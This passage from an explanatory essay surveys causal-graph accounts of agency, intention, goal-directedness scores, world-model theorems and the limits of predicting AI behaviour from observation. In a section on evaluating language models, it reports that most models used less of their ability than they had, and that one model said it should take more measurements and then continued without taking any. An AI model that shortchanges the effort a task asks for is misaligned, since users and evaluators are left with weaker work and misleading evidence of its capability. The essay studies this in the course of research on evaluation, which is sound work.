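However, perfect knowledge has to include more than the arrows. To respond to the temperature the room would have had if left untouched, the agent must also know today's weather and what the timer was going to do. That temperature may never occur, so it can't influence anybody. The arrow from the untouched room to the heater has to represent the agent's forecast of that temperature, and perfect knowledge guarantees that the forecast is right. As in MIRI's solution, a model of the outcome comes before the act.

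Compagno and Zennaro also want to distinguish the effects an agent intends from side effects. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits. In their simulation, the agent smokes if its pleasure would have been above 1 without its intervention. Removing the tar doesn't change how often it smokes. Fixing pleasure at 0 makes it stop, so they conclude that it smokes for pleasure.

But suppose we fix pleasure at 2, whether or not the agent smokes. By the same rule, the agent now smokes every time, even though smoking no longer adds to its pleasure. Someone who smoked only for pleasure would have no reason to smoke. The twin model lets an agent respond to the level of an outcome, but a reason to act depends on how the action would change the outcome.

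*The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention in a way that avoids this problem. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire. But if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire to get the money, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

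### Do the alternatives fail?

Compagno and Zennaro set seven requirements for a model of intentional action and compare three existing approaches against them. The first adjusts the heater's background factor so that the heater happens to be on about as often as the weather is bad. The second adds an intention variable, with an arrow from room temperature to the intention and another from the intention to the heater. The third is the dated graph, where an earlier temperature influences the intention.

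| Requirement | Background factor | Extra variable | Dated graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the untouched system as a separate model | no | no | no |
| Shows what the agent responds to | no | yes | yes |
| Shows what the agent aims at | no | yes | yes |
| Explains correlations that the agent creates | no | yes | yes |
| Separates intended effects from side effects | no | yes | yes |
| Has no loops | yes | no | yes |
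| Needs no dates | yes | yes | no |

Compagno and Zennaro conclude that only their own model meets all seven. Their objection to loops is fair for the graph room → intention → heater → room, but they put models with decision and utility nodes in the same category, citing *The Reasons that Agents Act* as an example. That paper's definition requires a graph with no loops and has no variable for intention. It infers what an agent intends by comparing the agent's options, as with Bob and the fire. Compagno and Zennaro do not discuss mechanised graphs, which are probably the closest alternative to their proposal. The mechanised graph for the mouse has no loop either.

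Their other main objection is that including the agent in the model makes the agent just one more mechanism. This is partly right once we have filled in a policy, but until then an influence diagram leaves the tenant's rule open. Unlike the twin model, the diagram doesn't specify what the heater does if nobody acts. A modeller who needs to include that can treat the timer as another possible rule.

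Mechanised graphs make it easier to tell agents from other mechanisms, because a tenant's decision rule has arrows from the mechanisms it adapts to and a timer's rule has none. The agent in the twin model is less clearly an agent by this standard. Like the outdoor sensor, it would keep turning on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room, unless the modeller wrote it a new rule.

The twin model does have practical advantages. It can be applied to a single set of undated records if the investigator knows how the untouched system works, whereas the arrows of a mechanised graph describe what the agent would do if other mechanisms changed. And while s-reachability assumes that agents choose the best available option, the twin model doesn't assume that they are rational, so it can represent somebody who smokes in order to damage their lungs.

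### Are reasons causes?

Compagno and Zennaro also object on philosophical grounds to treating intentions as causal variables, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if a certain kind of "why?" question applies to it, and that the answer gives a reason for acting instead of a cause. One of her examples is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. Why is he moving his arm? He is pumping. Why is he pumping? To poison the people inside. Each answer explains what he is doing by a larger aim, not by an earlier event that made his arm move.

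Georg Henrik von Wright argued in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) that an intention is too closely tied to the action to be its cause. We should be able to identify a cause separately from its effect, but we find out what people intend largely by seeing what they do, and we can't describe their movements as an action without attributing an intention to them.

Donald Davidson had defended the opposite view in 1963, that reasons cause actions. People can have one reason to do something but do it for another. Suppose Mr Jones likes green grass but waters the lawn only to get out of the house. Both reasons would justify the watering, so we can't identify the one he acted on by justification alone. For Davidson, the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to act. Davidson also denied that a close logical connection between a reason and an action rules out causation, since we can always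 describe a cause in terms of its effect.

A desire can cause an action without making it intentional. *The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses a familiar example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's desire to kill his uncle caused the death, but he did not kill him intentionally. The paper correctly treats the killing as unintentional by using Louis's own causal model, in which the pedestrian and his uncle are different people.

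Mechanised graphs support part of Davidson's view. To find out why Mr Jones waters the lawn, we could replace the grass with a kind that needs no water and give him time to notice. If he keeps watering, greenness was probably not his reason. If he stops, the way grass responds to water was a cause of his watering, in the sense these graphs use. Anscombe's followers could accept this too, because the cause is a fact about grass, not an event in Mr Jones's mind.

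It is harder to settle with a graph whether the intention itself is a cause. The intention would need its own node, and *Discovering Agents* advises using variables that are logically independent and that we know how to measure and change. On von Wright's view, an intention and the action that carries it out can't meet those conditions, while on Davidson's they can, perhaps because the intention is also a brain state that we could identify and alter without mentioning the action.

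## What experiment would show that a system pursues an outcome?

To find out why Mr Jones waters his lawn, we imagined replacing the grass and giving him time to notice. *Discovering Agents* turns this kind of experiment into a general procedure. Its criterion is that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

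The criterion is about altered conditions because a system can do well by accident. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed a different criterion, under which a system is an agent if describing its goal is a short way to describe its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* objects that if a system has only two possible actions, its behaviour is already so easy to describe that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description. It also objects that a description of what a system actually does can't distinguish a well-chosen rule from a lucky one.

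### From experiments to a labelled graph

The procedure starts with a list of variables, a mechanism for each, and an experimenter who can set any of them.

1. Find the arrows. To learn whether A directly influences B, fix everything else, change A, and see whether the probabilities for B change. Repeat this for every pair. The method works even if the graph has loops.
2. Take each arrow from one mechanism to another, and cut the first mechanism's variable off from everything it affects. If the second mechanism still responds, the first variable matters for its own sake and not just as a means.
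3. Now cut the second mechanism's variable off from everything it affects. If its mechanism stops responding, it was responding for the sake of those effects.
4. Call an arrow terminal if it passes both checks. The variable it comes from is a utility and the variable it leads to is a decision. Terminal arrows also group decisions and utilities into agents.

We can try this with the mouse on the ice, making each change last for many runs. In the first step, we find the two arrows we drew earlier, from the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

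Next, we hand out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ends up. Changing the ice no longer affects the mouse's rule, so the mouse's position was only a means. Getting cheese has no further effects to cut in this graph, so the arrow from the cheese passes the first check. Finally, we restore the original cheese setup and tilt the floor so that the mouse always slides to the right. The mouse's choice now makes no difference, and moving the cheese no longer changes its rule. The arrow from the cheese therefore passes the second check too, which makes the mouse's choice a decision and getting cheese its utility.

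### What the proof assumes

*Discovering Agents* proves that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and no two agents share a utility. | The procedure merges two agents or misses one. |
| Agents learn of every change to a mechanism and choose the best policy for it. | An agent that fails to adapt looks like an object. |
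| An agent with several equally good rules always picks among them in the same order. | Pointless switching looks like a response. |
| Only decisions have terminal arrows leading to their mechanisms. | The procedure labels something else a decision. |
| Experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any way. | Some arrows never show up. |

The first assumption rules out some ordinary situations. Suppose a robot helps a person and has to learn their preferences by watching them. The two share one utility, so the procedure treats all their decisions as belonging to a single agent. Or suppose Ann's action affects only Ben's payoff, while Ben's action affects both payoffs. Ben can't see what Ann does each time, but he learns her habits and adapts to them. Ann can benefit from choosing her habits with this in mind, but no path leads from her action to her own payoff, so the procedure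 doesn't identify her as an agent.

The third assumption matters when the floor is tilted. The mouse's choice then makes no difference, so it could switch sides for no reason just as we moved the cheese. We would wrongly conclude that it responds to the cheese for some reason other than the effects of its choice. The fifth matters if, for example, we can only set the chance that the mouse goes where it intends to values between 0.6 and 0.9. The best choice is the same throughout this range, so we would never discover that the ice matters.

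*Discovering Agents* describes all the assumptions except the first as fairly harmless. The second seems demanding for real animals and people, who often fail to notice changes or find the best response. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure will still find a decision if the graph includes something the agent cares about enough, and if the experimenter can make a change that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. But the procedure may then also mislabel other things as decisions.

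The theorem assumes that the system contains agents and shows that the experiments would reveal them. It gives less support to the philosophical claim that anything that adapts in this way is an agent.

### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

The rock that happens to fit a pipe fails the test. A thermostat fails too because, like the outdoor sensor, it would keep turning on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room.

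But if the thermostat's designers had known about the rewired heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. *Discovering Agents* therefore counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. It does the same for programs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Once training ends, the program is frozen and generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it under the new conditions would produce a different program, so the training process passes the test.

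This means that a frozen program could play a game very well without being an agent. *Discovering Agents* accepts this, arguing that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. By the same reasoning, if a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would pass the test.

The line between adaptation and observation is harder to draw. A language model's weights are usually fixed after training, but if a user tells the model that two buttons have swapped functions, it may well press the other one. We could say that its policy is a rule for responding to prompts, which hasn't changed, or that its policy for pressing buttons has adapted to what the user said.

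The labels also depend on which variables we include, so we can't ask whether something is a decision without first saying what else is in the model. In another example from *Discovering Agents*, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each label is reasonable for its own graph, since somebody did decide to make that thermometer.

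### The actor and the critic

Choosing the wrong labels can hide what a system influences. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each available action, and an actor has the objective of choosing the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is accuracy, so its utility is minus the square of the difference between its prediction and the actual reward. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward.

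Suppose one button brings a reward of 1 and another brings 3, and the actor tries both often enough for the critic to learn this. The actor will then choose the second button. If the second button stops bringing a reward, the critic will learn to predict 0 for it, and the actor will switch to the first. But if we hold the critic's predictions at 1 and 3, the actor will keep pressing the second button. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of the state to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the mechanism of the state to the actor's rule.

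The actor and critic together steer the world towards higher rewards, but a modeller could easily miss this by treating the critic as the only agent and the actor as a fixed component. In that graph, no path of arrows leads from the critic's predictions through the state or the reward to its utility. The test for an instrumental control incentive then gives the wrong result, that the system is not trying to influence either one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2019 as a reason to doubt the whole method of reading incentives from graphs.

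The procedure in *Discovering Agents* avoids the mistake by labelling the actor and the critic as separate agents with separate utilities. However, the test for incentives only works for one agent, so it can't be applied to the corrected graph. A simpler graph, action → state → reward, is more useful here because it treats the whole system as one agent, and the test then finds the expected incentives on the state and the reward.

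### Can records alone reveal an agent?

All of these tests require someone to change mechanisms. *Discovering Agents* leaves detection from records alone to future work. Compagno and Zennaro attempt it with the house on a timer, where a relation between the weather and the heater would mean that either the graph is wrong or somebody is regulating the room.

Compagno and Zennaro tested this by simulating 10,000 records from the house without an agent and 10,000 with an agent who runs the heater only if the room would otherwise be cold. A standard test at the 5 per cent level found a relation between the weather and the heater only in the second set. Their agent's rule gives a correlation of about 0.58 between cold weather and the heater, so a few dozen records would usually have been enough to detect it.

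They acknowledge that some agents would escape detection. Someone who switched the heater on and off at random would create no correlation between the heater and the weather, although the heater might be on more or less often than before. Someone who always did what the timer would have done would leave no trace.

A fixed heating schedule is a rival explanation that the simulation did not include. Suppose a caretaker has set the heater to run for the three coldest months of the year and stay off for the other nine. Every day is cold in those three months, and a third of days are cold in the rest of the year. The weather is then cold with the heater on for a quarter of all days, cold with the heater off for another quarter, and mild with the heater off for the remaining half. The simulated agent produces exactly these proportions. The room temperature depends on the weather and the heater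 in the same way in the caretaker's house and the agent's, so we could not tell the houses apart from records of these three variables, however many we had.

Compagno and Zennaro rule out such cases by assuming that the background factors are independent, which a shared influence from the season would violate. If we suspect the season, we can record it too and check whether the heater is still related to the weather within each part of the year. But we can't do this for a common cause we haven't thought of. Records can also hide a real causal link, because a good thermostat leaves almost no correlation between the heater and the room's temperature.

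We would learn much more from two experiments. In the first, we keep the room warm with a second heater, and in the second, we rewire the original heater so that it cools.

| What runs the heater | If the room is kept warm | If the heater cools the room |
|---|---|---|
| calendar | runs as before | runs as before |
| outdoor sensor | runs as before | runs as before |
| thermostat | stays off | runs in the cold and makes it worse |
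| tenant | stays off | tenant stops using it in the cold |

The first experiment shows whether the heater responds to the room, and the second shows whether its controller can adapt when the heater's effect changes. The calendar may still be evidence of an agent, because the caretaker presumably wanted warm rooms and would rewrite the calendar after learning that the heater had been rewired.

### A score instead of a verdict

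The procedure in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

To calculate the score, we choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For each achievable level of expected utility, we find the most random policy that reaches it. When there is a single decision, this policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). If β is 0, the choice is completely random, and as β increases, the best option becomes more likely. We pick the β whose policy best predicts the system's behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that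 this policy assigns to the system's choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is then also 80 per cent, so the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect.

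MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a small simulated grid, where a program moves beside a cliff while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. The score for the true goal fell from 2.4 when 10% of the program's moves were random to 0.2 when 50% were. For optimal policies, the score was 37.8 when the goal was one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when it was two, three and four squares. An easier goal generally gives a lower score because more policies achieve it, so success is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

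MacDermott and colleagues also had a computer search for the utility function that best explained the program's behaviour. The scores from this search stayed between 32 and 36 even for the larger goals, because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those counted. For the goal of one square, the search gave 34.3, lower than the score for the true goal, so it had evidently missed the best explanation. They warn that the search gives only a lower bound on the best possible score.

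The score and the adaptation test can disagree. Suppose rocks come in ten sizes and only one size blocks the pipe. If we treat a rock's size as a choice, that size is the uniquely best choice for blocking the pipe, so a rock of that size gets the maximum score of ln 10, or about 2.3. A frozen policy that plays a game well would also score high, because the score describes behaviour under one set of conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that observing a system under interventions could separate its true goals from those that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

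They object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it. The procedure finds no agent if we treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable, but finds one if we redraw essentially the same model with the location as a mechanism. Distinguishing changes that last for many runs from changes to a single run partly answers this objection, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a run. This is the same difficulty as with the language model and the swapped buttons.

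The score also depends on which variables we choose. Any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. If we leave out the variable that a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that conceptual ambiguities in such measures are hard to resolve, and that any workable measure would have to account for social practices.

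### Testing language models

A system can also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort with the ratio

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements have random errors of about 10 per cent. Suppose that picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, that the model could reach 17 cm by measuring as well as it can, and that it actually reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. They estimated what a model could achieve by testing it separately on parts of the task, such as finding the height of a single block, and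 using simulations to combine the results.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each task. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

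Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so longer conversations were not the main reason for the shortfall. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the ratio measures something stable about them.

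A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean a model has weak goals, because the ratio covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals effectively. The ratio also relies on models trying harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model were equally careless on both, researchers would underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness.

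A more recent study comes closer to changing what an action does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. They first reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, and none made a significant difference to the model's performance. They then added a key that opened a door on the way to the goal. The model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

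Removing the door made the key useless. *Discovering Agents* has a similar second step, which cuts a variable off from its effects to see whether it still matters. In 83 per cent of runs, the model left the key alone, as we would expect if it pursued the key only as a means. In the other 17 per cent, it picked up the key. Only about 3 per cent of moves were not optimal, but 75 per cent of those were towards the key. The key may have had some attraction of its own, perhaps because keys are usually worth collecting in games.

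In a third test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent on the same grids without it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key lowered the success rate, but with about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

They also trained probes, small programs that estimate what a network represents from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This helps to interpret the model's mistakes, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be a sensible way to reach the goal on the model's inaccurate map.

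## Must a system that pursues outcomes contain a causal model?

The language model that moved through grids had a rough internal map of them. People have long asked whether a system needs something like this to succeed at pursuing an outcome. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem that people often quote only by its title. They thought it could be the basis of a theoretical neurology, because a brain regulates the body and so would have to model its surroundings.

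### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator and the rest of the system together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which measures how spread out the probabilities are and is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state of the rest of the system, so the regulator always takes the same action when the rest of the system is in the same state.

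The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can drop all but one of them.

This is much weaker than the title. In our house, running the heater only in cold weather keeps the room warm every day, so the entropy is zero. Leaving the heater on all year does the same. "Always on" is a constant function of the weather, so by the theorem's standard a heater that is never switched off is a model of the weather. A heater that runs in cold weather and follows a coin toss in mild weather is also optimal, but it isn't a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby allow for such regulators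 and call them unnecessarily complex.

### What a choice about a jumper reveals

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, remark that drawing the usual lesson from this theorem takes some imagination, and they prove a more demanding one. Their agent makes a single decision in an environment that somebody can alter. Its regret is the best policy's expected utility minus that of its own policy. An alteration, called a shift, can set a variable to a fixed value, transform its value without regard to other variables (swapping "on" and "off", for example), or pick one of several such changes at random, with known probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise under it.

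If the agent has zero regret under every such shift, then in almost all environments one can recover from its choices the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences utility. If its regret is small, one can recover an approximation, which may miss weak arrows and whose error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

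The house's outdoor sensor, for example, runs the heater in cold weather but misfires one day in ten. Before seeing the house, a visitor has to decide whether to bring a jumper. With the jumper, utility is 0.7 whatever the temperature. Without it, utility is 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is cold. The visitor should therefore leave the jumper at home if the probability of a warm room is above 0.7.

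Now the owner announces that tomorrow, with probability q, somebody will switch the heater off, and that otherwise the room will be warm for certain. Let w be the probability that the room is warm when somebody has switched the heater off. The two choices are equally good when

qw + (1 − q) = 0.7, or w = 1 − 0.3/q.

We know the utilities but not w, so we vary q and watch what the visitor does. A visitor with zero regret leaves the jumper at home when q is below 0.6 and brings it when q is above 0.6. The switch at 0.6 gives w = 0.5, which is the correct value of P(T = 1 | do(H = 0)).

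A visitor who relied on correlations would never bring the jumper, because on past days when the heater was off, the room was warm 90 per cent of the time. When the heater is certain to be off, this visitor's expected utility is 0.5 instead of 0.7, a regret of 0.2. To keep regret low under this shift, a visitor must know what happens when somebody switches the heater off, and predicting this from the correlation gives the wrong answer.

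We can learn other parts of the graph from other announcements. Suppose that with probability q the weather will be cold and the sensor will behave as usual, and that otherwise somebody will chill the room. The owner can't control the weather, but the visitor can still tell us what they would do. The room is then warm with probability 0.9q, so the visitor switches at q = 0.78. From this we learn how often the sensor works in cold weather, although the visitor never sees the sensor.

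If we know only that the visitor's regret is at most 0.03, the switch in the first example could come anywhere between q = 0.54 and q = 0.66, so w could be anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.55.

The house also shows why the theorem covers only "almost all" environments. In mild weather the room is warm whatever the heater does, so the visitor's choices about a jumper can't be used to work out how often the sensor misfires in that weather. Environments with this exact indifference have measure zero among possible environments, but in this one the visitor doesn't need to know the misfire rate.

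Two other conditions are more restrictive. The agent has to do well under a very wide range of shifts, and its decision must not affect the other variables that determine its utility. The second condition excludes the tenant and the thermostat, which both act by changing the room. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop it because it mainly simplifies the proofs. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses the excluded case.

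The ban on practice is also needed to show what the visitor knew beforehand. *Discovering Agents* treats adaptation as the mark of an agent, but allows the agent time to learn after each change. If the visitor could relearn what to do after every announcement, the same procedure would still give the right graph, but it would show only what the visitor could find out.

### Goals that take several steps

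In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent sees the current state and acts repeatedly in a finite environment where it can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

For example, the mouse on the ice succeeds with probability 0.75 when it tries to go right from the middle square. We give the mouse the goal of making ten of these attempts and either succeeding at most r times or succeeding more than r times. It has to commit to one of these two outcomes with its first move.

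An optimal mouse picks whichever is more likely. When r is 7, the probability of more than 7 successes is 0.53, so the mouse picks "more than 7". When r is 8, it picks "at most 8". This switch implies that the success probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred attempts, the range would narrow to between 0.744 and 0.754.

Richens and colleagues prove a general bound for imperfect agents. Let P be the true probability, n the number of sub-goals in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

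√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.06. A test of the method used a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agent failed completely on some goals of every length, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

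The result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. A mouse that wants to be on the right after its next move needs to know only which action is more likely to get it there, whether the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on every one-step goal puts no limits on any single transition probability.

The visitor with the jumper also makes only one decision, yet reveals a probability, because the owner's announcements contain a known probability, q, that we can compare with the unknown one. The mouse's ten attempts serve a similar purpose, because r can be set anywhere from 0 to 10.

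Varying the goal reveals less about causes than varying the environment. Suppose each state has two variables that change together, such as the temperature and humidity of a room. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how each action changes the pair, even if it doesn't know whether temperature affects humidity or the reverse. It would need to know that if somebody installed a dehumidifier. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, adds that these probabilities don't determine counterfactuals either, such as where the mouse would have ended up on this run if it had gone left.

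Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions of the 2025 proof, which requires an agent that never chooses at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both requirements, but for agents that choose at random the proof requires δ to be below one half. This limit is needed because a mouse that tosses a coin to choose between the two ways of achieving its goal succeeds half the time. That is always at least half the best possible rate, yet the mouse's choices carry no information about the ice.

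Nayebi's result assumes only low average regret, and it also covers agents that see only part of their situation. Suppose two histories look the same at the last moment, but some event will follow with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them has to bet the same way in both cases and wins half its bets, when it could have won 90 per cent. Low regret therefore rules out such a memory. Simple bets on whether an event will happen show only whether the agent's predicted probability is above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi compares the event with lotteries of known probability, much as the owner varied q. The tests also have to be varied. If one answer is nearly always right, an agent that always gives it, like the heater that was left on, will do well with almost no information about its environment.

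### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. Suppose a printed card lists the mouse's best first move for each value of r. We could read down the card, see the best move change between 7 and 8, and work out how slippery the ice is. A mouse that followed the card would never do this calculation. We designed the goals and did the arithmetic, so the model appears as an explicit number only in our notes.

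Still, either the agent or its designer had to learn about the ice before the card could be filled in. The theorem does support this weaker conclusion, that the information must have got into the policy somehow. A capable agent is also unlikely to consist only of such cards. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so an agent of reasonable size would probably have to work out its answers from something more compact. This engineering argument is plausible, but the theorems do not prove its conclusion.

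The dispute is partly about what "model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers use "world model" for many kinds of system, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. On that usage, the card is a world model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a similarly broad sense of "model" to revise Conant and Ashby's theorem in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises the result, an outside observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates from what it senses. The model is then part of the observer's interpretation, and the regulator need not represent anything.

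We can test whether an agent uses a model by changing the model and checking whether the agent's choices change to match. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues did this with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity represented the state of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training. This result is much better evidence that a system uses a model than successfully extracting a model from its behaviour.

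Richens and colleagues worry that such tests are circular, because requiring an agent to respond correctly to these changes nearly amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. This worry applies to a proof that takes the correct responses as a premise, but it seems less serious for an experiment, where the network might have failed to respond correctly.

### A controller that needs almost no model

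The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can often measure what it needs instead of predicting it. Kennaway's controller, dO/dt = k(R − P), is an example, because it never measures the weather. Its output still varies with the weather, which is roughly what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. But the controller can't forecast the weather or predict how warm the room would be with the heater off.

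The only causal fact built into the controller is that more output makes the room warmer. Let g be the heater's strength, so that P = gO + D. The controller brings the room to the dial setting for any positive g, so it still works with a weaker heater, as it does with open windows or a house full of guests. If somebody rewires the heater so that g is −1, any gap between the room's temperature and the dial setting grows exponentially.

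This is a counterexample to the slogan about good regulators, but not to Richens and Everitt's theorem. The theorem applies only to systems that keep regret low under a wide range of shifts, and this controller fails if the heater is rewired. It would also fail at harder goals. To have the room warm by seven in the morning using the least fuel, it would need information about how quickly the room heats up.

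Conant and Ashby themselves thought that correcting errors after they occur was a primitive form of regulation. A cow's brain regulates this way when it responds to a drop in blood temperature, but a blast of icy air on the skin makes the cow produce heat before its blood cools. Acting in advance takes more knowledge, because the response has to suit a loss of heat that hasn't happened yet.

### From known settings to new ones

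If capable agents contain causal models, we might be able to learn an agent's model from its behaviour and then predict what it will do in other settings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how far this can work. It assumes that an AI chooses what is best according to its causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where we have observed the AI.

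In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Treatment A succeeds in 40 per cent of patients and B in 60 per cent, so the AI prefers B. Among the two fifths of patients who have normal blood pressure, B always succeeds and A succeeds half the time. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal.

The records do not show how the other three fifths of patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were normal. From the patients we know about, B succeeds in at least 40 per cent of all patients and A in at least 20 per cent. Each treatment could succeed or fail in the remaining 60 per cent, so B's advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. The paper gives two models that fit all the records. In one, B succeeds in 80 per cent of patients on the second drug and A in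 20 per cent. In the other, A succeeds in 80 per cent and B in 40 per cent. We can't tell which model the AI has learned, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Prediction becomes possible when the new setting is close enough to the old one. If patients with naturally normal blood pressure had the same success rates and made up more than two thirds of all patients, we could rule out treatment A. The remaining patients would be too few to reverse B's advantage, however they responded. Observing the AI in other settings also narrows the range.

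These limits are compatible with the recovery theorems, which assume that we can observe the agent under a huge range of shifts. We worked out the visitor's beliefs from choices made under the owner's announcements. Someone trying to predict an AI's behavior before deploying it usually lacks the equivalent observations, and collecting them would mean testing the AI in the new conditions anyway.

If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed, and we know nothing about the change, then no past behaviour lets us rule out any decision. The same is true if the AI pursues a different utility from the one we measured and we know nothing about how the two are related.

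An AI's beliefs about fairness and harm are even harder to infer, at least when we define those terms by counterfactuals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* calls a decision fair if, according to the AI's model, the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Any record of behaviour is consistent with the AI believing that its decisions are fair in this sense. Behaviour does limit what the AI can believe about harm, but the limits can be wide. Treatment B harms a patient if it fails and A would have worked. In the original setting, B succeeds in 60 per cent of patients and A in 40 per cent. Those overall rates are consistent with the AI believing that B harms nobody, or that it harms 40 per cent of the people who receive it.

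## What changes when several agents adapt to one another?

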